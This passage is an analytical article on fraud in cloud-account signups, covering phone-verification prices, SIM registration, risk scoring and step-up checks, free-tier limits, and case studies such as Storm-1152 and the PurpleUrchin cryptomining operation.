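| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | LinkedIn, TikTok | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |

The university does not specify whether "Amazon" includes AWS. COTSI lists AWS and Google Firebase, a service for app developers, among the platforms it covers, but its methodology gives no price for either. *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), which the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth copied from the news site Malaysiakini, gives a price of 5 cents for Google, apparently for a Malaysian number in late December 2025. The announcement gives no price for Microsoft accounts. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft,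 but its price is a poor guide to Azure's because Azure has a separate signup.

Even if an AWS or Azure verification cost ten times the Amazon figure, it would be a tiny fraction of the $200 or $300 of credit that Azure and Google Cloud offer new customers. A price this low matters mainly to someone who needs accounts in bulk, and hardly at all to someone who wants a single account under a name that isn't theirs.

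Prices are so low partly because sellers use the same SIM card on hundreds of platforms. Even if each platform allows only one account per number, that account has to cover only a small part of the SIM card's cost. No provider can prevent this reuse alone, and Maleki and colleagues do not include it in their model.

The listed price also covers only an attempt at verification, which may fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. They attributed the gap largely to the difference between virtual and physical SIM cards. If a buyer had to pay for failures, a 21% success rate would mean that each verified account cost nearly five times the listed price. Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the paper, told The Jerusalem Post that its method of measuring costs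 was sound. One seller rejected the "gray market" label and said its customers included software testers and people protecting their personal data.

A high price can reflect demand as well as strong checks. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's lead authors, suggests that WhatsApp is expensive partly because it vets users more strictly. But in the 30 days before national elections, prices also rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, with no such link for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. A cloud provider that sees the price of its own accounts rise should check whether demand has changed before attributing the rise to its defences.

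### SIM registration and the price of a number

A phone number's country affects what the number proves about its user, as well as its price. In some countries, anyone can buy a prepaid SIM card without giving a name. Others require buyers to show identification, so the phone company has a name that investigators may be able to obtain. The cloud provider doesn't see that name, much as it doesn't see what a bank knows about a cardholder.

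Some 160 governments had required registration of prepaid SIM cards by the end of 2020, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a policy page from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. The US, the UK and the Czech Republic had decided against it. A prepaid number from one of those three countries is therefore less likely to lead to its holder's legal identity than a number from a country with well-enforced registration.

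GSMA opposes mandatory SIM registration and says there is no empirical evidence that it directly reduces crime. Its members have to run the registration schemes, so they have an interest in the matter. According to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*, the European Commission asked member states for evidence in 2012 and found no benefit in a common EU approach. That finding is narrower and leaves open whether a well-designed national scheme could help.

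Registration does seem to affect prices. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to both the cost of SIM cards and identity rules, so the two effects are hard to separate. Türkiye is a more useful case because verifications are relatively expensive there even though SIM cards are cheap. Registration is complicated and ties the number to a passport. But in Malaysia, which also requires proof of identity, the average price was only 40 cents in December 2025. The details of the law probably matter a good deal. Malaysia was planning to limit each citizen to two prepaid cards per phone company, which would still allow 24 cards across the 12 licensed companies.

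If a provider accepts numbers from every country, an applicant need only pay the price in the cheapest one. Japan's price of $4.93 offers little protection if the applicant can use an 8-cent number from somewhere else. Some companies told NSTAC that they compare the number's location with the applicant's address, which makes it harder to use a number from a cheaper country.

Governments have also begun to restrict SIM farms, equipment that holds many SIM cards. The UK passed a law against them in April 2025. CNews' *Мошенникам не дадут SIM-боксы, даже если очень попросят* (2026) reported in August that Russia had approved a ban on selling such equipment to individuals, due to take effect in about six months. An earlier Russian law against registering accounts for third parties led sellers to suspend verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, but they kept selling numbers from other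 countries.

The market in phone numbers for fake accounts can be very large. In October 2025, police in several European countries broke up a single operation and seized 40,000 active SIM cards. ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims* puts the number of fake accounts linked to it at almost 50 million. The phone numbers came from more than 80 countries and, SecurityWeek reported, were registered in other people's names.

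In Lrytas' *Nauja sukčių schema* (2026), the head of cybersecurity at the phone company Telia in Lithuania warns that criminals are using social media to pay young people to register SIM cards in their own names. The phone company has checked a real identity document, but someone else receives the verification codes sent to the number.

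## Scoring the device and the behaviour

A thief with full card details and a rented phone number can pass both the card and phone checks. To catch such cases, some providers combine signals from the device and the applicant's behaviour into a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely the signup is to be fraudulent.

AWS, Google and Microsoft have not published the models that score their own signups, but all three have sold fraud-detection tools to other businesses, and the documentation for those tools explains the method in some detail. AWS closed Amazon Fraud Detector to new customers on November 7, 2025, according to its *Amazon Fraud Detector availability change*. Microsoft stopped selling Dynamics 365 Fraud Protection on February 3, 2025, and scheduled support to end a year later. Google still sells reCAPTCHA, now as part of a larger product called Fraud Defense.

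The documentation is a good guide to how this kind of scoring works, but only indirect evidence of what happens when somebody opens a cloud account, because the companies may use other signals on their own customers.

### The signals

A device fingerprint is a set of facts about a device, such as its browser version, screen size, language and time zone. The combination can be rare enough to recognise the device when it comes back, even though each fact is common. Businesses that used Microsoft's tool installed a script on their web pages to collect such data from visitors' devices.

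The network address shows roughly where the connection comes from and which company runs it. One example rule from AWS sends an account for review if its score is high and its phone number and network address belong to different countries. Fraud teams also count events over time. Microsoft calls these counts "velocities", and one of its examples is the number of new accounts from a single network address. A couple at home could open two accounts in a day, but fifty in an hour probably come from a script.

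Fraud checks can also use an applicant's email address. AWS's *Prevent fake account sign-ups in real time with AI*, a worked example for developers, describes a system that looks for throwaway inboxes and for "tumbling", where somebody uses a new variation on an address for each signup. The system refuses both before it calculates any score. Google Cloud's *Detect and prevent account-related fraudulent activities on websites* explains that a business can send Google an applicant's email address or phone number, and Google then draws on what it has seen of that identifier on other sites. A business can scramble the identifier first to protect its users' privacy, but it then loses the benefit of what Google has seen elsewhere.

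Google also advises businesses to load its script in the background on every signup page. A script like this can record how an applicant moves through the site and fills in the form. People pause and correct their typing, whereas a simple bot may complete ten fields in a fraction of a second.

For a cloud provider, the most useful signals may be links to earlier accounts. AWS's example uses a graph, a database of connections, to link accounts that share a postal address, phone number or network address. If an applicant gives a new name and card, but the phone number matches an account closed last week for non-payment, the graph shows the connection immediately. Google's tool also flags signups with many related accounts, though Google warns that such accounts aren't necessarily bad.

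All of these signals can have an innocent cause:

| Signal | What raises suspicion | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Device** | Many earlier signups from the same device | A shared computer in a library or laboratory |
| **Network address** | A VPN, or a country that does not match the billing address | Privacy, travel or an employer's network |
| **Email address** | A throwaway or brand-new address | Someone who keeps a project apart from personal mail |
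| **Form filling** | Answers that arrive faster than anyone can type | A browser or password manager that fills in forms |
| **Links** | Details in common with closed accounts | A relative, a colleague or the previous holder of a phone number |

Device and behaviour signals are good at detecting bots and people who already have accounts, but they provide very little evidence of legal identity or of who controls an account.

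### From signals to a score

Amazon's tool used a model that learned from past signups instead of simply adding points for each suspicious signal. A business using the tool supplied the details of each signup, labelled as fraud or legitimate, and the model searched for combinations that were more common among the frauds. This helps because a signal such as a VPN may be unremarkable by itself but quite worrying alongside a new email address and a foreign card.

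AWS's *Catching fraud faster by building a proof of concept* says to train the model on at least 10,000 records, 500 of them fraudulent, and ideally on three to six months of data. The model then gives each new signup a score from 0 to 1,000, where higher is riskier. Google's scores run from 0.0 to 1.0, and a lower score means more risk.

#### Where the labels come from

The labels come largely from chargebacks and confirmed abuse. Google Cloud's *Annotate assessments* lists chargebacks as evidence that an earlier payment was fraudulent. It also suggests that a new account may have been fraudulent from the start if other users flag its messages as spam. Google Cloud asks businesses to report payments that they or the card issuer refused, along with the issuer's reason, such as a wrong security code. Kelly and Saade write that cloud providers can retrain their systems on each confirmed case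 of abuse, and that false alarms are also useful for training.

Labels like these arrive late. AWS says that fraud can take 30 to 45 days or more to come to light, and advises businesses to leave the latest four to six weeks out of the training data. A model trained this way has no examples of a trick that appeared last week, so the fraud team has to write rules by hand to catch it.

The training labels are also crude. AWS's *LabelSchema* lets a business merge its own categories, such as "fraud" and "abuse", into a single label that the model accepts. Training then treats someone who used a stolen card the same as someone who sent spam from an account in their own name, even though asking for an identity document might expose the card thief but would not stop the spammer.

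The provider will probably label a customer as legitimate if they give a false name but pay every bill and attract no complaints. As the data includes more of these customers, the model will rate similar signups as safer. A low score therefore predicts that the customer won't cause a loss, but it isn't evidence that the name on the account is real.

Finally, the provider never learns how the applicants it refuses would have behaved. If a model wrongly rejects students who use VPNs, the provider will have no record of those students paying their bills, and the next model may repeat the mistake. One remedy is to accept a small random sample of applicants who would normally fail, tightly limit what they can use, and track what they do.

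#### What a score of 900 means

AWS's *Model scores* ties each fraud score, out of 1,000, to a false positive rate, the share of honest applicants a business would flag if it set its threshold at that score. The rate is 2% for a score of 900 and 10% for a score of 600. A score of 900 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of fraud. To work out the chance that a flagged applicant is a fraudster, the business also needs to know how common fraud is and how much of it the model catches.

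AWS's proof-of-concept guide has figures that make the conversion possible. In its example, a line at 500 catches 53.2% of fraudulent signups and flags 0.4% of honest ones. Lowering the line to 150 catches 74% but flags 3%. (These rates don't fit the table in *Model scores*, so a score from one model can mean something quite different from the same score in another.)

Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants are fraudsters. About 106 fraudsters and 39 honest people score 500 or more, so 73% of that group are fraudsters. About 42 fraudsters and 255 honest people score between 150 and 500, so 14% of that group are fraudsters. Among applicants who score below 150, about 0.5% are fraudsters, but that group includes 52 of the 200 fraudsters.

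### Accept, refuse or check further

After scoring an applicant, a provider can accept them, refuse them, or ask for a step-up check, an extra check that only risky-looking applicants face. AWS's developer example accepts applicants who score up to 650, refuses those above 850, and emails a code to those in between, optionally adding a CAPTCHA. If the applicant switches network or browser partway through, the system scores them again.

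AWS built that demonstration on made-up data, so its two cut-off scores are only examples. By the table in *Model scores*, a cut-off of 850 would refuse slightly more than 3% of honest applicants, which most businesses would find hard to accept. A provider can work out better cut-offs from what its customers are worth and what fraud costs it.

#### When to accept

Call the probability of fraud *p*, the value of an honest customer *V* and the loss from a fraudster *L*. Accepting an applicant brings in, on average:

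(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

Refusing brings in nothing. If those are the only two options, the provider should accept whenever the expression is positive, which happens when:

*p* < *V*/(*V* + *L*)

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest customer is worth $200 and a fraudster costs $800. The provider should then accept anyone whose probability of fraud is below 20%, because at 20% the loss from one fraudster cancels out the gain from four honest customers.

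*V* is profit, not revenue. *L* should be the cost of supplying the stolen computing plus any fees, a total that may be far below the list price. *L* counts only the provider's own losses, so harm to anyone else does not change the threshold.

#### When to ask for more

Suppose a step-up check costs *c*, stops a share *d* of fraudsters and drives off a share *a* of honest applicants. Compared with accepting everyone, it pays when:

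*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*aV*

The left side is the fraud loss the check prevents, and the right side is the price of the check plus the value lost when honest applicants give up. In this example, *V* and *L* are unchanged, and the check has a price of $1.50, stops half of fraudsters and puts off one honest applicant in ten. For an applicant with a 2% probability of fraud, it prevents $8 of losses and costs $21.10 in total. At 30%, it prevents $120 and costs $15.50. The two sides are equal at a fraud probability of about 5.1%.

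But at 30% the provider would otherwise have refused, because 30% is above the 20% line. The check therefore has to beat refusal as well. Its average result is:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*V* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

At 30% this comes to $4.50, so checking is only slightly better than refusing the applicant, and above about 31% it is worse. With these numbers, the provider should accept applicants below 5.1%, check those between 5.1% and 31%, and refuse the rest.

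Applied to the three groups from AWS's example, the rule gives these results per applicant:

| Score | Share of applicants | Probability of fraud | If accepted | If checked | If refused | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 150** | 96% | 0.5% | $195 | $175 | $0 | Accept |
| **150 to 500** | 3% | 14% | $60 | $97 | $0 | Check |
| **500 and above** | 1% | 73% | −$531 | −$245 | $0 | Refuse |

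Only about three applicants in a hundred would face the document check. Providers ask so few people for documents mainly because some honest applicants give up when asked. The price of the check matters much less. If the check were free, the threshold at which it becomes worthwhile would fall only from 5.1% to 4.8%, whereas halving the share of honest people who give up would lower it to 2.8%. A provider that wanted to check more of its customers would therefore do better to make the check easier than to look for a cheaper supplier.

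If 2% of 100,000 applicants were fraudulent, checking everybody would prevent $800,000 of losses but cost $2.11 million. Nearly all of that cost would come from losing the 9,800 honest people who abandoned their applications.

The savings from a fraud score depend on what a business does with it, as AWS's own example shows. Out of 1,000 signups, 20 are fraudulent, and the model flags 10 of those along with 10 honest people. At $150 per fraud, that prevents $1,500 of losses. Investigating the honest people costs $50 and running the model costs $30, which leaves $1,420. If the business instead refused everyone the model flagged, and each honest customer was worth $200, it would lose $2,000 by turning them away and end up $530 worse off than if it had done nothing.

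The formulas treat every fraudster as equally costly and equally likely to fail the check. In practice, someone planning a large theft has more reason to invest in passing, so *d* may well be lowest where *L* is highest. The right numbers are also hard to find. To measure *a*, for instance, a provider would have to know which of the people who abandoned the check were honest.

### Fake accounts in bulk

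Most signup traffic may come from bots. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that between April 2024 and April 2025 the company blocked about 1.6 million bot signup attempts an hour and thwarted $4 billion of fraud attempts. The $4 billion covers attempts against Microsoft and its consumer and business customers, not Azure alone. It is the total that fraudsters tried to take, which is usually much more than they would have got.

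Practical 365, a website for Microsoft administrators, reports that Microsoft received 15.9 billion requests to create accounts in the first half of 2025, more than 90% of them from bots. That is roughly 3.3 million bot requests an hour, but the same article says Microsoft blocks nearly 2 million an hour. The two figures may cover different periods or different stages of signup. Either way, a fraud rate of 2%, as in the example above, could only describe the applicants left after a first filter has removed most of the bots.

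#### Storm-1152

Storm-1152 is Microsoft's name for a group based in Vietnam that sold ready-made Microsoft accounts and a service for getting past CAPTCHAs. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime*, the group created about 750 million fraudulent accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars, so a typical account can't have brought in more than a few cents. Buyers included Octo Tempest, an extortion group also known as Scattered Spider.

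These were mostly email accounts, not Azure accounts, but an Azure applicant first needs a Microsoft or GitHub account. They also disrupted other companies' signups. In March 2023, according to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*, fake Outlook and Hotmail users flooded the free trials of a large Microsoft customer and caused outages. The customer then blocked all new signups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which presumably stopped the attack but also shut out honest users of those services.

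Microsoft had been using machine learning against this kind of account creation since 2022, but the problem kept growing. On December 7, 2023, it obtained a court order in New York to seize the group's US infrastructure and take its websites offline. Signup traffic fell by about 60%. Microsoft notes that this closely matches the 60% or more of signups that it or its partners later identified as abusive and suspended.

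The word "later" suggests that before the court order, Microsoft's signup checks were letting in more abusive accounts than honest ones, and the company was catching the abusive ones only afterwards. The scoring had not fixed this, but a court order against one seller did.

The group returned with a new website aimed at the CAPTCHA that Microsoft gets from Arkose Labs, a bot-detection company, and Microsoft filed a second suit the following July. Arkose says the group had begun using AI to imitate the patterns of human behaviour that detection systems look for. Arkose has a commercial interest in portraying its opponents as sophisticated, but one would expect such imitation once providers started to score behaviour.

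### Tests meant to stop bots

A CAPTCHA works only if its task is easy for people and hard for software. Even when such tasks were plentiful, CAPTCHAs gave little protection because attackers could cheaply hire people to solve them, and AI systems have now weakened that protection further.

*COGNITION* (2025) measured how well AI models that handle both images and text solve these tests. With prompts that the researchers had not optimised, the models succeeded on the first attempt 42.3% of the time on average. Websites often allow several tries, and a model with that success rate gets through within three attempts about 81% of the time if each try is independent. The models succeeded less than 20% of the time on some kinds of test, including ones that involve counting dice or matching a rotation.

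A newer design, described in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026), did better still. People passed 98.8% of the tests, while AI agents that operated a web browser mostly failed. The agents often found the right part of the screen but then did the wrong thing, such as pressing "submit" when they needed to drag an object. Giving them more steps or a bigger budget didn't help. This is encouraging, but AI agents have improved a great deal since February, and weaknesses like clumsiness with a mouse tend to disappear. A provider would be unwise to rely on the gap without measuring it again.

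*HLL* (2026), a benchmark from June, has a setting in which the agent must give the right answer and also pass checks on the actions that led to it. The puzzle therefore also collects behavioural signals. These are harder to fake than an answer alone, though Storm-1152 was already working on imitating them.

Google, which runs the best-known CAPTCHA, now warns in *A defender's guide to mitigating account takeover and bot-driven fraud* that classic tests are vulnerable to sophisticated attackers, both human and human-like. It recommends that businesses watch for fraud throughout a customer's dealings with them. Google sells tools for doing this, but the advice fits the evidence.

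Honest customers may increasingly ask AI agents to fill in forms for them. If they do, a test that detects automation will block some customers the provider wants.

### Refusals without a reason

In *Repeated OR_BACR2_44 error during GCP free trial billing activation*, a post on Google's developer forum, a student named Ahmed reports trying for months to activate a free trial for an academic project. Google's support team replied that it could not activate the billing account and was "unable to provide any further details regarding this decision". Support later suggested trying again, with the same result. Ahmed offered to send identity documents, payment details or proof of studies and asked for someone to look at the case, but the post mentions no way to do any of this.

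Another forum user replied that the error was common and suggested a different browser, device or card. Google Cloud's official advice is similar and includes trying a private browsing window and temporarily disabling extensions such as ad blockers. If changing browser can turn a refusal into an acceptance, the refusal was weak evidence about the applicant.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Google was right about Ahmed, and one forum post does not show how often this happens. AWS's guide recommends that businesses using its tool start with a false positive rate of 1%, or 5% when choosing cases for manual investigation. At 1%, a provider with a million honest applicants would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

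The case for secrecy is that explaining refusals would help fraudsters evade the checks. If a provider told a fraudster that the network address was the problem, the fraudster would change it and apply again. Anyone who collected enough refusals with reasons attached could work out much of the model. Arkose remarked on how quickly Storm-1152 adapted to each new defence, and explanations would have made that easier.

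However, a group like that can learn a lot without explanations by submitting thousands of signups with small differences and seeing which ones succeed. A student with one laptop and one bank card can't do that. Secrecy therefore slows professionals somewhat, but it also leaves honest applicants with no information about why they were rejected.

Fraud tools can already give reasons for their scores. AWS (2022) added a feature to its fraud tool that reports how much each input contributed to a score, and Google's Fraud Defense returns reason codes with its verdicts. Both give the reasons to the business, which can then decide what to pass on. These reasons show which inputs moved the score, but not whether the score was right. Someone who learns that their network address counted against them may still not know what to do about it.

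A provider could reasonably tell an applicant that the billing address doesn't match the bank's records, or that an old account has an unpaid balance, while keeping the details of device and network scoring secret. Disclosing those two reasons reveals very little, because Google Cloud already lists both publicly as common causes of failure.

Some honest people will still be refused only because their device or connection is unusual, and they need a way to appeal. Whether appeals make the provider money depends on how many fraudsters the check behind them stops. If 40% of a group of refused applicants are fraudsters, then on the earlier illustrative figures, offering them the check that stops half of fraudsters would lose the provider $53.50 per applicant compared with refusing them all. A check that stopped 90% would gain $74.50 per applicant, and would still be worthwhile if it cost $20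 instead of $1.50. Each honest person who passed would also give the provider a label for its model that it could not have got any other way.

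## Limiting what a new or free account can use

A provider that is unsure about an applicant can open the account anyway and limit what the account can use. If the applicant turns out to be a fraudster, the loss on that account stays small. This works even if the provider doesn't know who the customer is, as long as it can stop one customer from opening thousands of accounts.

### What the free offers allow

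AWS redesigned its free offer in July 2025. According to AWS (2025), new customers get $100 of credit at signup and can earn up to $100 more by using certain services. They choose between a Free plan, which has no charges, and a Paid plan, where AWS charges for whatever the credit does not cover. The table compares the Free plan with three rival offers, using the terms published by AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Oracle (*OCI Cloud Free Tier FAQ*).

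| | AWS Free plan | Google Cloud Free Trial | Azure free account | Oracle Free Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credit** | $100, plus up to $100 more | $300 | $200 | $300 |
| **Time limit** | 6 months | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Main restrictions** | No services that could use up the credit at once | No GPUs, Windows servers, mining or quota increases | No Marketplace purchases | Capacity limits |
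| **When it ends** | Account closes; 90 days to upgrade before deletion | Servers stop; 30 days to upgrade before deletion | Services stop; 30 days to upgrade and regain access | 30 days to upgrade; a small permanent allowance continues |
| **What upgrading adds** | All services | GPUs, outside companies' AI models, the right to request higher quotas | Purchases beyond the credit | Different capacity limits, newer services such as AI |

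GPUs (graphics processing units) are an obvious target for abuse because these chips suit AI and some kinds of cryptocurrency mining. A quota limits how much of a resource, such as GPUs or processor cores, an account can use. Google Cloud (2025) limited trial customers to eight processor cores at a time, in terms it has since replaced. The trial credit limits how much a customer can use in total, while the core limit slows that use and gives the provider more time to notice abuse.

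AWS now limits free use more through the credit than through machine size. AWS's *Track your Free Tier usage for Amazon EC2* lists only two small machine types as free for accounts that predate the change. Customers on the new Free plan can choose from six, including some larger ones. This makes sense because a larger machine uses up the credit sooner.

New customers can instead choose the Paid plan, which gives them the same credit and, according to AWS, lets them use all services "immediately". The Free plan protects honest customers from a surprise bill, but someone who never intends to pay can avoid its restrictions by choosing the Paid plan. To limit that person, AWS would need separate caps on new paid accounts, which some providers told NSTAC they use. Azure also lets customers skip the free account, but they lose the $200 credit if they do.

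On June 15, 2026, Oracle halved the Arm-based computing in its permanent free allowance, which had been unusually generous, to two processor units and 12 GB of memory. InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026) reports that the company made no announcement and that some users found out when their servers shut down. Support staff reportedly told customers that pay-as-you-go accounts could still use the old amount for free, although this distinction did not appear in Oracle's documentation. If the staff were right, a customer could double their free allowance by agreeing to pay for anything beyond it.

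### Why free credit needs a card

The four companies charge the card only if the customer upgrades. AWS says it needs a payment method to verify identity and prevent abuse. Oracle says it has to make sure "that you are who you say you are", although a card check cannot establish that.

The card is more useful for limiting each customer to one free offer. AWS refuses its credit to anyone who has ever had an account, and Oracle allows one free account per person. To enforce these rules, a provider must recognise returning customers, and a card is harder to replace than an email address. Oracle also refuses prepaid and virtual cards, which are easier to replace. The companies also have a commercial reason to ask for a card early, since AWS customers who upgrade do not have to enter their payment details again.

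Google Cloud's Starter Tier, offered to users of its AI Studio development tool, also lets anyone with a Google account put an application online without providing a card. Google manages the project, sets the quotas and restricts it to certain regions, partly to prevent abuse. To use other Google Cloud services in the same project, the customer has to set up billing.

#### Applicants asked to pay first

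Some applicants report that Google asks for money before starting a free trial. In a forum thread from November 2025, a user named عدنان_مهداوي described signing up with a valid credit card and being told, "Your free trial requires a prepayment." A reply said this was how the trial worked, even though the documentation didn't mention it.

Google does document a prepayment for one payment method. In India, Google Cloud requires customers who use UPI, a system for paying directly from a bank account, to prepay an amount that is typically 500 to 1,000 rupees (roughly $6 to $11). But Indian applicants have reported the same request with other methods:

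- sourabhvourabh paid 1,000 rupees through online banking after Google did not accept their card, and then could not find a way to get the money back. Another user in the thread reported getting a refund within a day of asking.
- A user posting as Midjourney, in *Cannot reopen closed Billing Account to start Free Trial*, met the request after signing up with a credit card and gave up.
- The customer in *Google Cloud billing account suspended after UPI autopay setup* paid 1,000 rupees, had the account suspended, and then faced a second request for 1,000 rupees when adding a debit card. Google's support chat had recommended a card because Google could verify cards more reliably.

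One likely reason for asking for some money first is that automatic charges are harder to rely on in India, so the provider may be unable to collect later. Under central bank guidelines, customers set up a mandate for recurring card payments, and AWS (2024) uses these mandates only for invoices of up to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $170.

A prepayment is better evidence than a card hold because the applicant actually pays. It also makes bulk abuse more expensive: someone opening 1,000 accounts would have to tie up a million rupees, even if Google eventually returned it. But honest applicants have to find the money too, and a student who came for a free trial may give up at that point.

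### PurpleUrchin

The PurpleUrchin operation opened free accounts in bulk to mine cryptocurrency. It mainly used services that build, test or run programmers' code on the provider's computers, such as GitHub, Heroku and Buddy. Morin (2022) published the first report on it, *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, for the security company Sysdig.

Sysdig noticed the operation when one of its tools flagged suspicious behaviour in a package on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. It then found more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. Some of the GitHub projects disappeared while Sysdig was watching, and Morin could not tell whether GitHub or the group had deleted them.

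Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected more than 250 GB of the operation's data and published its findings in January 2023. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* counts more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku, and traces the group's activity back to August 2019. Sysdig had seen about 2% of that number, though the comparison is slightly unfair because Unit 42 counted accounts created over a long period and many may have closed by the time Sysdig looked.

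The group was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute at its peak in November 2022. Sysdig had published its findings the month before, so publicity alone did not stop the group.

Unit 42 also found accounts with unpaid bills, which suggests the group used fake or stolen cards to go beyond the free limits. One of the largest unpaid balances it found was $190, though it suspects others were much larger.

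Platforms had already been tightening their free offers because of earlier abuse. Morin says providers added CAPTCHAs or required a valid credit card, and that PurpleUrchin got past a number of these defences. Michael Clark, also of Sysdig, told TechTarget that providers would end up charging more or withdrawing their free tiers, which would hurt honest users.

Card checks can also miss accounts that customers get through a partner. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes miners who used Google's AI development service through free courses on the learning site Coursera, which included free access to Google Cloud. A provider has to limit accounts like these as well as those opened on its own signup page.

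### When abuse pays

Opening accounts in bulk makes money only while each account yields more than it costs to open. Suppose an abuser can take computing with a list price of *C* from an account before it runs out or the provider closes it. If each dollar of that computing earns the abuser *r*, and opening the account costs *k*, abuse pays when:

*rC* > *k*

A provider can reduce *C* by lowering the cap or closing bad accounts sooner. It can reduce *r* by withholding hardware suited to mining, and it can raise *k* through its signup checks.

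Sysdig's estimates give a value for *r*. Morin calculated that the group would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, and the same computing would cost a paying GitHub customer about $103,000. Each dollar of computing therefore earned the group about 0.13 cents. Morin put the cost of a free GitHub account at $15 a month, so one account would have earned about 2 cents a month. Accounts on the other services, at $7 to $10 a month, would have earned about a cent.

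These sums are tiny, but so was the cost of an account. Maleki and colleagues allowed half a cent for an account's costs other than a phone check. Without that check, a GitHub account would have paid for itself in about eight days. A verified phone number at 12 cents, the Cambridge index's average for Amazon, would have extended that to about six months. A phone check would have made the mining unprofitable if the platform closed bad accounts within a few months, unless the group could use the same number for several accounts.

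The result depends heavily on *r*, which was far higher for Ho Jun Jia. He used about US$5.4 million of computing to mine Ether worth around $1.9 million, valued at the price he got for what he sold. That is 35 cents of Ether per dollar of computing, more than 250 times PurpleUrchin's rate.

| Computing taken from one account | Earnings at PurpleUrchin's rate | Earnings at Ho's rate |
|---|---|---|
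| **$200** (the full AWS or Azure credit) | 27 cents | $70 |
| **$300** (the full Google Cloud or Oracle credit) | 40 cents | $105 |

At Ho's rate, even a fairly expensive stolen identity would be worth buying for a single free trial. The difference comes partly from the price of Ether at the time and partly from hardware, since Ether miners mostly used GPUs and PurpleUrchin used ordinary processors. Google's ban on GPUs during the trial may therefore protect it more than a smaller credit would, because cutting the credit from $300 to $200 reduces a miner's earnings by only a third.

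Abuse can cost a provider a lot even when the abusers make little or no profit. For every dollar PurpleUrchin earned, it used about $750 of computing at list prices. The platforms' real cost was probably lower, especially if some of the machines would otherwise have stood idle.

Morin suggests that the mining could also have been a trial run for more valuable currencies, preparation for an attack on a small currency, or cover for something else. Any of these would make an account worth more to the group than its mining income, so the provider would need tighter limits than the calculation implies.

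### The customer who needs one small server

Miners are sensitive to caps because they need a lot of computing. Someone who wants a server to host a fake login page or receive stolen data may need very little. If the server is worth *S* to them, opening an account pays when:

*S* > *k*

The cap no longer matters, provided it allows one small server for long enough. All of the main free offers do:

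- Google Cloud lets customers with a billing account in good standing run one very small server free of charge, with no end date.
- Azure includes 750 hours a month on a small machine for the first year, and the longest month has 744. After the first 30 days the customer must have moved to pay-as-you-go, but Azure charges only for use above the free amounts.
- AWS's initial $100 works out at 2.3 cents an hour over six months, which should be enough for the smallest machine on the Free plan.
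- Oracle's permanent allowance includes two servers.

Suppose an attacker values a server at $50 and pays 12.5 cents for an account with a verified number, so the account is worth 400 times its cost. At PurpleUrchin's rate, a provider could make mining unprofitable by capping each account at $94 of computing. That cap would not stop an attacker who needed only $5 of computing, and a cap below $5 would leave a student very little to learn with.

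Raising *k* doesn't help much either, because a check would have to add nearly $50 to the cost of an account to deter this attacker. The attacker could also skip the free offer and pay a few dollars for the server. The provider mostly cannot see what its customers run, so it would have no obvious reason to look more closely at one who pays.

### Earning a higher limit

A customer who needs more computing can usually get it without further proof of identity. On AWS, they select "Upgrade plan" and confirm, and on Google Cloud, they click "Activate" twice. Neither company lists a further identity check among these steps. The main change is that the provider can now charge the customer. Google Cloud also offers higher quotas to paid accounts than to free ones.

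For most services, Google then charges the customer at the end of the billing cycle, or earlier if their costs reach a set threshold, which limits how much they can owe before Google tries to collect. Each charge also tests the payment method, since a card that passed a one-dollar hold may fail when charged a real sum. For some services, including access to its Gemini AI models through AI Studio, Google requires payment in advance and stops the service when the balance runs out. Prepayment leaves Google with little to lose from an unknown customer apart from chargebacks, so it has little financial reason to find out who they are.

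Payment history can also raise a customer's limits. Some providers in NSTAC's report lift their caps on computing power as a customer builds trust. Google's invoicing option has required a year as a customer and a record of steady spending.

Paid bills are strong evidence that a customer is honest. Suppose, for example, that 2% of new customers are fraudsters, and that each monthly payment succeeds for 30% of fraudsters and 99% of honest customers. Suppose also that the provider sets each customer's limit so that its expected loss is $4 per customer.

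| Bills paid | Probability of fraud | Limit that keeps the expected loss at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2% | $200 |
| **One** | 0.61% | $650 |
| **Two** | 0.19% | $2,140 |
| **Three** | 0.06% | $7,050 |

Three payments justify a limit 35 times higher, even though the provider has learned nothing about the customer's name. These figures are invented, but a provider with good records could estimate its own.

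A fraudster can exploit such a schedule by paying a few small bills and then running up a large one. If each of the three bills was $50, the fraudster would pay $150 to get a limit of $7,050. At Ho's rate of 35 cents per dollar, mining with the full $7,200 of computing would bring in $2,520.

The provider can prevent this by tying the limit to how much the customer has paid, as well as how often. If it lets the unpaid balance reach *m* times the total paid so far, a fraudster using their own money makes a profit only when:

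*r*(1 + *m*) > 1

At 35 cents, that means any *m* above about 1.9, so a provider that rents out GPUs would have to keep the limit below roughly twice what the customer has already paid. A growing business might find that very restrictive. At PurpleUrchin's rate, *m* could be as high as 750.

This defence is aimed at fraudsters who want to make money from the computing and leave the last bill unpaid. Someone who uses a false name but pays every bill will earn the same limits as an honest customer. Someone else may even pay the bills. Marc Merrill's finance staff paid some of Ho's before anyone discovered the fraud, so an account in a stolen name built up a genuine payment history.

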